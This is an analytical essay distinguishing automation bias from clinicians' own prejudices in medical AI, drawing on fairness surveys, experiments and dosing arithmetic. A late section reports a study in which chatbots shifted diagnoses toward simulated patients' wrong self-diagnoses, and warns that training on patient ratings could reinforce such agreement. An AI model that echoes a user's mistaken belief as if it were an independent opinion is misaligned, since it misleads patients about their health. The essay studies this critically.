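Early accounts of user bias concerned people clicking on web pages. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) list 23 kinds of bias in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, including user interaction bias. They took the concept from a 2018 article on web bias by the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. In their definition, the bias can come from the user interface or from the user's own "self-selected biased behavior".

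Both subtypes they describe come mainly from the interface. Presentation bias arises because people can click only on what a page displays. Ranking bias arises because people assume the top results are the most relevant and click on them more. Neither requires prejudice. Ranking bias is quite close to automation bias, since the user accepts the machine's ordering without checking the results further down.

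Mehrabi and colleagues do not list automation bias. Their "social bias" involves a similar change of mind, in which someone about to give a product a low rating sees other people's high ratings and gives a higher one. But the influence comes from other people, and the machine only displays their opinions.

Mehrabi and colleagues are concerned with user behaviour largely because it can become training data. People click on the top result, the search engine uses those clicks as a measure of popularity, and the result stays at the top. A hospital could create the same loop by retraining its prescribing software on doctors' orders. Dr Marsh, who gave paracetamol to a man in severe pain because of a stereotype, would then be training the software to recommend the same treatment for similar patients.

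*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) classifies biases by direction. A prejudiced person labelling data creates a "user to data" bias, and an algorithm that gives someone biased results creates an "algorithm to user" bias. Automation bias fits the second direction fairly well, because the software's error passes to the doctor. Dr Marsh fits neither, since his prejudice directly affected a decision about a patient.

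Ferrara (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, traces bias in AI to data, algorithms and users. He defines user bias as users bringing their own prejudices "into the system", knowingly or not. They may supply biased training data or interact with the system in a way that reflects their biases. This definition covers Dr Marsh, though "into the system" suggests Ferrara was thinking mainly of prejudices that change the software. It also leaves out the interface, which was half of the earlier definition.

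Ferrara's table of bias types lists neither user bias nor automation bias. It includes "interaction bias", which sounds like user interaction bias but means that the system treats people unfairly, for example when a chatbot responds differently to men and women. A search for "interaction bias" will therefore find papers about opposite problems.

### Both biases in one medical list

Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, list over-reliance and user interaction bias separately. They identified 29 sources of bias, from the collection of images to the use of the finished program. Seven arise mainly during use. One is automation complacency, which they attribute to over-reliance on automation and discuss together with automation bias. Another is user interaction bias, which occurs when a biased interface or users' "inherent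 biases" affect their decisions.

Drukker and colleagues cite Goddard's systematic review in their entry on complacency, where they describe people losing track of what the automation is handling. In their entry on user interaction bias, they cite the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues and two other works on bias in data and algorithms. The two entries share no sources, so the separation seems to come from combining two literatures. Drukker and colleagues do not report testing whether the biases are distinct. They say they kept some types of bias separate that other authors might have merged, so that readers would find the names they knew.

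Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt treated user characteristics, such as experience and trust, as factors that make automation bias stronger or weaker. They did not themselves distinguish user bias from automation bias.

One example of user interaction bias that Drukker and colleagues give looks more like automation bias. A screen displays an AI model's COVID-19 result so prominently that users miss signs of other heart or lung disease in the image. These users may have no prejudice about the patient. If they stop looking because the software has given an answer, they make an omission error through automation bias.

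Their other example fits the name better. Software displays a patient's race, sex or age beside the image, and this information amplifies a prejudice the user already had. If "user bias" means only the biases people bring to a system, it covers this example but not the COVID-19 one.

### Where the lists disagree

Other authors classify automation bias differently. In *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023) include it among four biases that arise when clinicians interact with AI, which makes it a kind of user-side bias. The other three are a feedback loop in which the program relearns errors that clinicians accepted, "rejection bias" caused by too many alerts, and AI's tendency to withhold resources from protected groups. None of the four is the clinician's own prejudice, which is surprising for a review of fairness.

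Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) also list automation bias but not user bias in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies. They warn that the people who label training data can introduce bias, which covers a radiologist whose prejudice affects the labels. They have no separate entry for prejudice that affects how a radiologist uses the finished program.

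According to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC classifies user interaction biases as human cognitive biases. Automation bias would also fit in that category, since it is partly a mental shortcut, but as a separate type.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, pairs "decision-automation bias" with "automation-distrust bias". People with automation-distrust bias disregard useful output because they are sceptical of AI or give too much weight to common sense and human expertise. In one teaching case, software estimates the probability of breast cancer from mammograms, health records and genetic data. Some clinicians reject its warnings about very early cancers because they cannot confirm the cancers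 themselves.

The workbook's cases do not refer to specific projects, so they illustrate the definitions but are not evidence of how often these biases occur. The clinicians might have had good reason to want confirmation before telling a patient that she had cancer. Distrust of automation is only one possible cause of under-reliance. Another is alert fatigue, in which a doctor learns to ignore a particular system after many useless warnings. A doctor who distrusts automation, by contrast, may dismiss a new system on its first day.

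Leslie and colleagues put confirmation bias in a different category from automation-distrust bias. But their example of confirmation bias is someone who trusts professional intuition over an algorithm and so dismisses its recommendations. This example is almost the same as their description of automation-distrust bias, so the same doctor could fit either category.

The table compares the entries in six of these works.

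| Work | Over-reliance on automation | Users' own prejudices or beliefs | Distrust or dismissal of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | No entry | User interaction bias | No entry |
| Ferrara | No entry in the table of types | User bias, defined in the text | No entry in the table of types |
| Drukker and colleagues | Automation complacency | User interaction bias | Mentioned under cognitive and behavioural bias |
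| Leslie and colleagues | Decision-automation bias | Confirmation bias | Automation-distrust bias |
| Ueda and colleagues | Automation bias | No entry among clinician biases | Rejection bias |
| Brady and colleagues | Automation bias | No entry | No entry |

Both Ueda and Leslie also list "informed mistrust", which is scepticism among patients rather than clinicians. Patients from groups that medicine has mistreated may avoid care or withhold information because they expect, perhaps correctly, that an AI system will be biased against them.

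### Four differences

Distrust of automation is a preference that people bring to a system, so it is a user bias in the broad sense. But people arguably bring too much trust as well. Dr Hall, who dropped morphine because of a false warning, may have believed for years that computers catch what doctors miss. Automation bias would then be a kind of user bias, as the classification by Ueda and colleagues suggests.

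The objection is right about where trust comes from, but the two biases still differ in where the error about the patient comes from. Dr Hall got the idea that morphine was wrong for this man from the warning, since her trust in computers could not have given her that idea by itself. Dr Marsh already held his false belief beforehand. Because both doctors had a bias in mind, it is more useful to ask whether the bias was a belief about the machine or about the patient than to ask whether one existed.

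They also differ in direction. In automation bias, an error passes from the software to the person, while in user bias it passes from the person into the decision, and sometimes into the software's training data. Retraining can therefore lead from one to the other. If a program trained on the orders of doctors like Dr Marsh recommended paracetamol and Dr Hall followed it, her error would still be automation bias, but the false belief behind it would have come from a colleague's prejudice.

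Automation bias depends on the system's advice, or on the user's expectation that the system would warn them if something were wrong. User bias is a prejudice that can affect even a decision made with pen and paper. Software may make user bias easier to notice, because overriding the advice leaves a record.

The last difference is who is harmed. A user's prejudice harms the people it is about, while automation bias endangers any patient for whom the system is wrong. Ferrara defines bias as systematic error that leads to unfair outcomes, but automation bias does not have to be unfair, because the system's errors could be spread evenly among patients.

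This is the least reliable of the four differences for identifying a bias. In another teaching case from Leslie and colleagues, software looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in patients' speech. Its developers used recordings mainly of native English speakers from a region with a distinctive speaking style. The program produces false positives when GPs across the country use it, and many GPs abandon their own correct assessments even though the patients did well on tests of memory, concentration and orientation. An auditor might find that GPs wrongly referred more people with certain accents and conclude that the GPs were prejudiced, when they had deferred to biased software.

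### Four tests

Hospital records alone have similar limits. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* found no study that had measured automation bias in endocrinologists' use of large general-purpose models. It lists tracking how often clinicians override advice as one available tool. But a low override rate could mean that doctors agree with good advice or that they have stopped checking it, and a high rate could come from alert fatigue, distrust, prejudice or poor advice.

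Controlled experiments can separate these causes. Drukker and colleagues recommend them for measuring both automation bias and parts of user interaction bias. The sickle-cell case can illustrate four changes to an experiment that would be especially useful.

One way to tell the two apart is to reverse the advice while keeping the case fixed. For the same patient, the software would recommend morphine to some doctors and paracetamol to others. If automation bias is present, more doctors will order paracetamol when the software recommends it. A doctor who firmly believes the patient is exaggerating will order paracetamol either way. Some response to advice is sensible, so the record should contain enough evidence to show which drug is right. In Lyell's experiment with medical students, a drug reference served this purpose.

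Another way to tell the two apart is to remove the advice. Without the software, errors from automation bias should become less common, while errors from user bias should remain. In Lyell's experiment, students seldom withheld a safe medicine when there was no false alert, so most of those errors depended on the software. But the comparison gives only an average, so it can't show what any one doctor would have done without the advice.

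Researchers can also present the same advice as coming from a human. People who follow advice because they consider machines superior should follow it less when they think it came from a colleague, while people who distrust machines should follow it more. The label should not change the effect of a stereotype about the patient.

This test cannot rule out automation bias in the wider sense of relying on a machine instead of checking. The physicians in Gaube's study did about equally badly with wrong advice under either label. They may not have trusted computers more than people, but a physician who accepts a program's wrong answer without checking has still relied on the program too much. The test shows whether reliance is specific to machines, which helps explain why it happens.

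The fourth change is to vary the patient's group by showing doctors the same medical facts with a different name, race or sex. Prejudice should change the decision even without advice, whereas automation bias alone should not. Any advice must be the same in both versions, because otherwise a difference between groups might come from the software, as in the Alzheimer's case. Group membership must also be medically irrelevant to the case. Mehrabi and colleagues note, for example, that levels of HbA1c, a blood marker used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complicated ways across sexes and ethnicities.

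This test detects only the prejudice it is designed for. A doctor might favour an old drug for all patients, and changing the patient's race would not reveal this. Researchers would have to vary the drug to test for it.

The table shows the pattern expected if only one cause is at work. "User bias" here means a prejudice about the patient. The table also includes selective adherence, which means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with one's own prior belief or stereotype.

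| Change | Automation bias | User bias | Selective adherence | Distrust of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the advice | The decision tends to follow the advice | The decision stays the same | The decision changes mainly towards advice that fits the belief | The decision changes little |
| Remove the advice | Errors caused by wrong advice become less common | The error remains | Errors that followed wrong advice matching the belief become less common | The decision changes little |
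| Relabel the source as human | People follow the advice less if faith in machines was the cause | No change | No change if the belief concerns only the patient | People follow the advice more |
| Vary the patient's group | No change | The decision changes, even without advice | The response to the advice changes | No change |

No single row separates all four causes. For instance, reversing the advice would not distinguish Dr Marsh from a doctor who ignores all computers, but changing the patient's group would, because the second doctor would treat both patients alike.

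Dr Marsh's one decision does not distinguish user bias from selective adherence either, because rejecting advice that contradicted his stereotype is consistent with both. If he would have ordered paracetamol without any software, his prejudice was enough to cause the error. He would be showing selective adherence if he would have ordered morphine on his own, but switched to paracetamol when a program recommended it for this man and ignored the same advice for another patient.

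### Weight of advice in a dosing decision

A doctor choosing between morphine and paracetamol either follows the recommendation or doesn't, but a doctor setting a dose can move part of the way towards the recommended one. The weight of advice measures how far the doctor moves, as it did for the pathologists' estimates of tumour cells.

Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 mg of morphine, the software recommends 20 mg, and the doctor orders 18 mg. The weight is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8, so the doctor moved 80% of the way to the software's dose.

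A weight of 0.8 could be reasonable. If the doctor's and the software's errors are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the software is

best weight = *D* / (*D* + *S*)

where *D* is the doctor's average squared error and *S* is the software's. This gives 0.8 when *D* is four times *S*, or roughly when the doctor's typical error is twice as large. For a doctor who is as accurate as the software, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.8 would be too much.

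The weight also helps to divide responsibility for a wrong dose. If *w* is the weight of advice, then

final error = (1 − *w*) × error in the first dose + *w* × error in the advice

If the right dose was 10 mg, the doctor's first dose was correct and the software's was 10 mg too high. The final order was 8 mg too high, and all of that error came from the software, as in Dr Hall's case.

Now suppose another doctor thinks the patient is exaggerating and plans 6 mg. The software correctly recommends 10 mg, and the doctor moves a quarter of the way, to 7 mg. The order is 3 mg too low, and the whole error came from the doctor's first dose. Researchers could learn little about this prejudice from the weight of 0.25, because the prejudice affected the dose before the doctor saw any advice. They therefore have to compare first doses as well as weights.

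Relying heavily on software can reduce the effect of a prejudice. Suppose doctors plan 10 mg for one group of patients and 6 mg for another with the same needs, and the software recommends the same dose for everyone. If the doctors give the recommendation a weight of *w*, the 4 mg gap shrinks to 4 × (1 − *w*) mg. The gap is 3 mg with a weight of 0.25 and 0.8 mg with a weight of 0.8. However, the higher weight would also pass on most of the software's error when the recommendation was wrong.

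That calculation assumes that doctors give advice the same weight for both groups, which they do not do in selective adherence. The invented figures below show how the patterns could differ when doctors believe that patients in group B exaggerate their pain but have no such belief about group A. All the patients need the same dose.

| Pattern | First dose, A and B | Weight of advice to raise the dose, A and B | Weight of advice to lower the dose, A and B |
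|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 10 mg and 10 mg | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| User bias | 10 mg and 6 mg | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Selective adherence | 10 mg and 10 mg | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 |

The automation bias row assumes that the software is no more accurate than the doctors, so a weight of 0.8 is too high. In the user bias row, the doctors respond to advice in the same way for both groups but start from a lower dose for group B. In the selective adherence row, they start from the same dose for both groups but readily accept advice to give group B less and mostly resist advice to give it more. Real doctors could show a mix of these patterns, since a stereotype that affects how they respond to advice would probably affect their first dose too.

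A study can easily miss selective adherence if it doesn't separate advice to raise the dose from advice to lower it. In the table, the average weight is 0.5 for both groups, so such a study would find no difference between them. Detecting selective adherence requires measuring how much the gap between groups changes with the direction of the advice. With equal numbers in each condition, this takes about four times as many participants as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

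The weight of advice also cannot measure every kind of automation bias. When a system fails to warn about a dangerous dose, it gives no recommended figure to put into the formula. Researchers would instead have to count missed dangers with and without alerts, as Lyell and colleagues did.

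## Cases where both biases act together

Some errors happen only when both the user and the machine are mistaken. In the earlier example, a doctor mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and the computer wrongly reads the ECG as normal. Suppose the doctor is unsure enough to plan a blood test for heart damage, but drops the plan when he sees the reading. He would have ordered the test without the reading, and he might have questioned the reading if he hadn't already suspected indigestion. The doctor formed the false belief himself, but the reading made him confident enough to act on it, so the origin of the belief explains only part of the error.

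In selective adherence, the machine's advice can support a user's belief about one patient's illness, as it does here, or about a whole group of people. The experiments below on stereotypes come from public administration and hiring, while the clinical ones deal with beliefs about the case.

### Stereotypes and predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed the concept of selective adherence and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published together in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If participants deferred to machines as such, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that they did.

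They repeated the comparison with 904 participants, this time also varying the teacher's ethnic background, and got the same result. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly with the source of the prediction, so the stereotype seems to affect which advice people believe, regardless of where it comes from.

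The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who neither deferred more to the algorithm nor showed selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by relying on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they could not test it, and civil servants also differ from the general public in other ways. The earlier positive result may also have been due to chance. It would be unwise to assume that the effect is common, since it appeared once and then did not appear in a larger sample.

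The finding about deference is more consistent, but like Gaube's result with physicians, it concerns only the label on the advice.

### German and Turkish names in a hiring experiment

Organisations often rely on a person to catch a biased program's errors. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, point out that selective adherence would undermine this safeguard, because a person who shares the program's bias would fail to correct its errors. The researchers tested whether people notice such a bias and whether people's attitudes affect how they respond to it.

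In their online experiment, 260 German-speaking adults helped choose applicants for two jobs, an AI manager and a software developer. For each job they saw eight men, each with a name, a photo, a short career summary and a score out of 100 that an algorithm had supposedly calculated. They could change any score. The applicants came in pairs with equal qualifications, and two of the four pairs matched a German man with a man of Turkish background. Half the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair. For the other half, the Turkish applicants scored about 10% lower than their German counterparts and never reached the final selection.

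Participants who saw biased scores changed them somewhat more than those who saw fair scores, and were dissatisfied with 60% of the final selections, compared with 50% in the fair-score group. Their changes also tended to favour the Turkish applicants. On average, they narrowed the gap within the German–Turkish pairs by about four points more than the fair-score group did, roughly half of the penalty.

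Far fewer recognised the problem, and only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores reported a bias in favour of Germans. Of the 130 who saw fair scores, 15 reported the same bias, so some of the 54 may have guessed or expected it. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, so some had perhaps corrected individual scores without noticing the pattern. A doctor would find such a pattern harder to see, because patients arrive one at a time and rarely in matched pairs.

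The evidence for selective adherence is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the total size of the score changes for each job. One of the six correlations was statistically significant, at −0.156. They interpret it to mean that people with more positive feelings towards Turkish people relied on the algorithm less. This interpretation holds only if a high score means fewer positive feelings, as the order of the answers (from "very often" to "never") suggests. Even if attitudes make no difference, the chance of at least one significant result in six separate tests is about one in four.

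The measure also fits the question poorly. It adds up changes in either direction for all eight applicants, but selective adherence would appear specifically as a failure to raise the Turkish applicants' scores. The published p-value matches a sample of all 260 participants, so the analysis seems to include the half who had no biased scores to correct.

The same problem affects the finding that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report the bias. This analysis also covers all 260 participants, although "no bias" was the right answer for half of them. The statistical model based on negative feelings classified 73.5% of participants correctly. Guessing that nobody had reported a bias would have been just as accurate, because 191 of the 260 had not reported one.

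Neither the hiring experiment nor those about teachers were clinical. Most participants in the former were students or employees, and more than three-quarters had no experience in human resources. Doctors have more training and a duty to their patients, which might protect them from bias. But they may also hold stereotypes, as Dr Marsh did, that these experiments did not test.

### False confirmation in pathology

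A wrong output can support a mistake that the clinician has already made. Researchers call this "false confirmation". Goddard's count of overturned correct answers does not include these cases.

The two biases may often act together. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The AI did not necessarily cause those errors, since many of the physicians would presumably have kept the same diagnosis without it, but by agreeing with them it may have removed a reason to reconsider.

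Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists preferred AI recommendations that matched their own judgment, and that those who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match it. In a study by Wysocki and others, participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted those decisions.

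Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in estimates of tumour cells that pathology experts made first without AI and then with it, apparently in the same experiment that produced the 38 harmful switches. The images came without clinical background, so stereotypes about a group of patients are very unlikely to have influenced the estimates.

The researchers began with cases where the expert's two estimates and the AI's prediction were all too high or all too low. The further the prediction was from the expert's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the prediction, with a coefficient of 0.61. This alone does not show confirmation bias. If *w* is the weight of advice, then

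final estimate − advice = (1 − *w*) × (first estimate − advice)

An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI would keep 61% of the original distance, whether or not the AI agreed with the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this, so they also checked whether the experts gave more weight to advice close to their own view.

For this, they used cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. They counted a prediction as close if it was within 15 points of the first estimate. In the "close" cases, the prediction also had to be wrong in the same direction as the expert.

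| Measure | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Regression coefficient for the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Regression coefficient for the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have given the AI's prediction more weight when it was close to their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation bias, but the way they selected the cases could account for some of the difference. When the AI was correct but far from an expert's first estimate, the case dropped out of the analysis if the expert adopted the prediction, because the final estimate was then correct, and stayed in if the expert resisted it. The "close" cases were not filtered this way, because experts who adopted the AI's prediction in those cases were still wrong. The selection therefore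 makes distant advice look less influential than it was.

Some suspicion of advice that is far from one's own estimate is also reasonable. This program made large errors on many of the images, so a prediction 40 points away from an experienced pathologist's estimate was a fair sign that the program might have failed.

The confidence ratings are also worrying, because the experts felt more confident when the AI's prediction was close to their own, although both were wrong in all 78 of those cases. Agreement is a good reason for confidence only if the two judgments can fail independently. A pathologist and a program may miscount for the same reason, such as healthy cells lying among the tumour cells.

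Rosbach and colleagues expected a ten-second countdown to increase confirmation bias, but the coefficient, 0.61 across all cases, was lower with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65). They conclude that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, and suggest that automation bias may have taken its place. But by the formula above, the lower coefficient only means that the weight of advice rose from 0.35 to 0.44, which is the same increase in reliance under time pressure that they also measured directly. They did not repeat the comparison of close and distant advice for each time condition, so the experts may have favoured advice close to their own view just as much under time pressure.

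In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues distinguish the two biases by mechanism. Automation bias is undue reliance on the machine's suggestions, and confirmation bias is selective processing of information. A single estimate can count as evidence of both, even though the distinction is clear in principle.

Suppose that 35% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 28%, the AI predicts 18%, and the pathologist settles on 20%. The pathologist has moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing to the wrong side, which is a harmful switch of the kind used to measure automation bias. The case also meets the definition of false confirmation, because all three figures are more than five points too low and the AI's prediction is within 15 points of the pathologist's first estimate. The pathologist was already inclined to guess too low,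 and the AI made the error larger.

When a prescription can only be right or wrong, no case can be both a harmful switch and a false confirmation, because a harmful switch starts from a right answer and a false confirmation starts from a wrong one. For estimates and doses, the boundary between the two depends partly on where researchers set their thresholds.

### The loop from prompt to trusted answer

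The pathology program made its predictions from the image, so the experts' beliefs could not change them. With a chatbot, the user's belief can influence the advice because the answer depends on what the user types.

Suppose a man with chest pain thinks he has indigestion. He tells a chatbot about a heavy meal and a burning feeling, and mentions only in passing that the pain spreads to his arm. The chatbot gives most weight to what he stressed and suggests an antacid. This suggestion partly repeats his own belief in more medical language, but he takes it as a second opinion and decides not to call an ambulance. His belief distorted the question, which is user bias, and he accepted the answer without checking it, which is automation bias.

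In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how far a patient's belief in a wrong diagnosis can move a model's diagnosis. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a set of medical licensing questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The language model GPT-4o-Mini played the patient. In the standard version, the simulated patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the details that supported it and played down the rest without leaving them out.

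Six models each talked with these patients for three rounds and then chose an answer. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a biased patient | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
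| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

The errors often matched the patient's belief, from 46.7% of errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33.3% expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong answers. That benchmark is probably too low, because the researchers had chosen the most misleading wrong answer for the patient to believe, and a model might have given that answer more often anyway. The falls in accuracy are better evidence of the patient's influence, because the cases were the same in both versions.

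Missing information only partly explains the models' failures. In another test, Zuo and colleagues gave the finished conversations to o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and let it choose the answer. With ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's biased conversations, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%, so those conversations must have contained much of the information needed for the right diagnosis. Accuracy also rose for four of the other five models, but fell by one point for GPT-4o.

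Zuo and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the loss, but much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis generally. Even when o1-mini made the final choice after other models had talked with the patients, accuracy was 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with biased patients than with neutral ones. The difference was only 2.1 points when o1-mini talked with the patients itself. The other models' questions and replies may already have reflected some of the patients' framing.

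All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-mini's small fall suggests that newer reasoning models may resist this kind of pressure much better. The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, keeping to a self-diagnosis throughout and describing it in medical terms, whereas real patients may only hint at what they fear. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the effect in ordinary use.

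The biased patients were also always wrong, so the experiment did not measure how well a model that favours the patient's view does when the patient is right. Such a model would presumably do better in those cases, but its agreement would still be less informative.

Suppose 100 patients each bring a diagnosis to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, and half of the diagnoses are right. The table compares a chatbot unaffected by the patients' beliefs with one biased towards them. The figures for wrong beliefs come from the experiment, assuming that the errors with neutral patients were spread evenly across the three wrong answers. The figure of 45 is also an assumption.

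| Outcome | No influence from the patient | Leaning towards the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 50 right beliefs | 32 | 45 |
| Agrees with the 50 wrong beliefs | 6 | 30 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 84% | 60% |

A patient who starts out 50% sure should be about 84% sure after an uninfluenced chatbot agrees, but only 60% sure after this one does. A patient who treats this chatbot's answer as independent support would be far too confident. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 89% and 85%, so the mistake would matter much less.

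The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether real patients make this mistake. The simulated patient kept its belief because its instructions required it to. It also did not see the diagnosis that the researchers scored, because each model chose its answer after the conversation had ended.

Zuo and colleagues argue that patients are likely to accept such answers, and cite research in which people often found chatbots at least as credible as clinicians. This is evidence that people trust chatbots in general, but not that they trust an answer more because it agrees with them or that they overlook how their own wording affected it. Some patients might ask again in neutral terms or see a doctor anyway. The pathologists felt more confident when the AI's prediction was close to their own, but they had good reason to consider it independent because they could not have influenced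 it.

An experiment on the whole loop would need real patients, who would state a diagnosis and how sure they were of it. They would then receive a chatbot's answer either to their own description or to a neutral summary written by someone else. Patients who understood the problem would gain less confidence when the chatbot agreed with them based on their own description than when it agreed based on the neutral summary. If their confidence rose equally in both cases, they would be treating a repetition of their own belief as a second opinion.

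Patients' trust could also affect later models. Developers often train chatbots on users' ratings of the answers, and Zuo and colleagues warn that patients may reward answers that confirm a mistaken belief. A model trained on those ratings would learn to agree more readily with later patients. Zuo and colleagues therefore recommend that medical experts supply the feedback instead of patients for high-stakes clinical tasks.

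## What reduces each bias, and what regulators require

After seeing the software's advice, Goddard's GPs changed 68 prescriptions from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. A remedy that prevented a third of each kind of change would leave about 45 helpful changes and 18 harmful ones. The GPs would show less automation bias, but their net gain would fall from 41 correct prescriptions to 27.

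A test of a remedy therefore has to measure what happens to correct advice too. If a remedy prevents a share *a* of the harmful switches and a share *b* of the helpful ones, the GPs end up with more correct prescriptions only if

27*a* > 68*b*

In other words, *a* has to be at least 2.5 times *b*. The advice in that experiment was wrong 30% of the time. If it had been wrong 5% of the time and the GPs had switched at the same rates, *a* would have to be about 20 times *b*. Making doctors more sceptical of all advice is therefore a poor remedy when the software is rarely wrong, unless its errors are much more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

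### Training and accountability

In Skitka's second experiment, students trained on omission and commission errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but did not miss fewer events. A trained person can question a wrong instruction, but has nothing to question when the system misses an event and stays silent. The error counts alone do not show whether the trained students also rejected more correct instructions.

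There is less evidence on training doctors. Qazi's trial cannot show whether its 20-hour course helped, because every physician had taken it. Training on a particular program's weaknesses might work better than a general warning, though this is an inference rather than a test result. A radiologist who knows that the software performs poorly on images from one scanner has a reason to doubt those outputs and accept the others.

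Accountability reduced errors in two of the three studies that examined it in Goddard's review. Its effect probably depends on what clinicians have to justify. A hospital might require a written reason when a doctor overrides the software but not when the doctor accepts its advice. Dr Marsh would then have to write that he thought the patient was exaggerating, and a colleague could challenge him. But Dr Hall could avoid the paperwork by accepting the false warning. The rule might reduce user bias but encourage automation bias, although the three studies did not test this.

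### Stated confidence and explanations

The 2012 review found one experiment in which people relied on a system more appropriately when it updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice. A confidence figure helps only if it tends to be higher when the advice is right. If a program reports 90% confidence for both right and wrong advice, the figure can't help a doctor tell them apart. A doctor who holds a stereotype could also use a 70% figure to justify ignoring unwelcome advice.

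Researchers have studied explanations more. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system, but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

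The review covers several fields and treats automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a clinic. But its conclusion makes sense, because an explanation that makes all advice more convincing will lead people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

An explanation should be more useful if it shows facts the doctor can check. If the false warning against morphine had shown the entry in the patient's record that triggered it, Dr Hall could have seen whether the entry was relevant. If the later recommendation had included the man's sickle-cell disease and his previous treatment with morphine, Dr Marsh would have found it harder to claim that it was meant for someone else. He might still have done so, like the participants in Wysocki's study who used explanations to justify decisions they had already made.

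### Prompts to verify

Prompts and instructions to verify did not help the students Skitka studied. The medical students Lyell studied checked less when they had alerts, even though they were told to check the alerts.

Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about getting people to check. They cite evidence that greater verification effort reduces complacency towards wrong AI recommendations, and propose explanations that encourage users to check for themselves. This is compatible with Lyell and Coiera's theory that automation bias is worse when output takes more effort to verify, because the effort a check requires is different from the effort a person puts into it. A prescribing system could make checking easy by displaying the latest kidney test beside a dose alert, and then ask the doctor to confirm the result before accepting the dose.

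Checking would not remove every error. Almost half of the students who looked up a falsely flagged medicine still withheld it. Someone with a prejudice may also look mainly for evidence that supports it, so Dr Marsh might have opened the record and noticed only how often the patient had received opioids.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A system can withhold its advice until the clinician has recorded an answer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a "generation effect", in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves. Clinicians who have worked out their own answer may therefore notice more easily when the advice conflicts with the evidence.

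Clinicians who answer before seeing the advice must do some reasoning of their own, but they may still judge the advice badly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns of "metacognitive offloading", in which clinicians stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning is adequate and the output fits the case. Goddard's GPs typed a prescription before seeing the advice and still gave up an estimated third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. All of them answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have deferred more often if they had seen the advice first.

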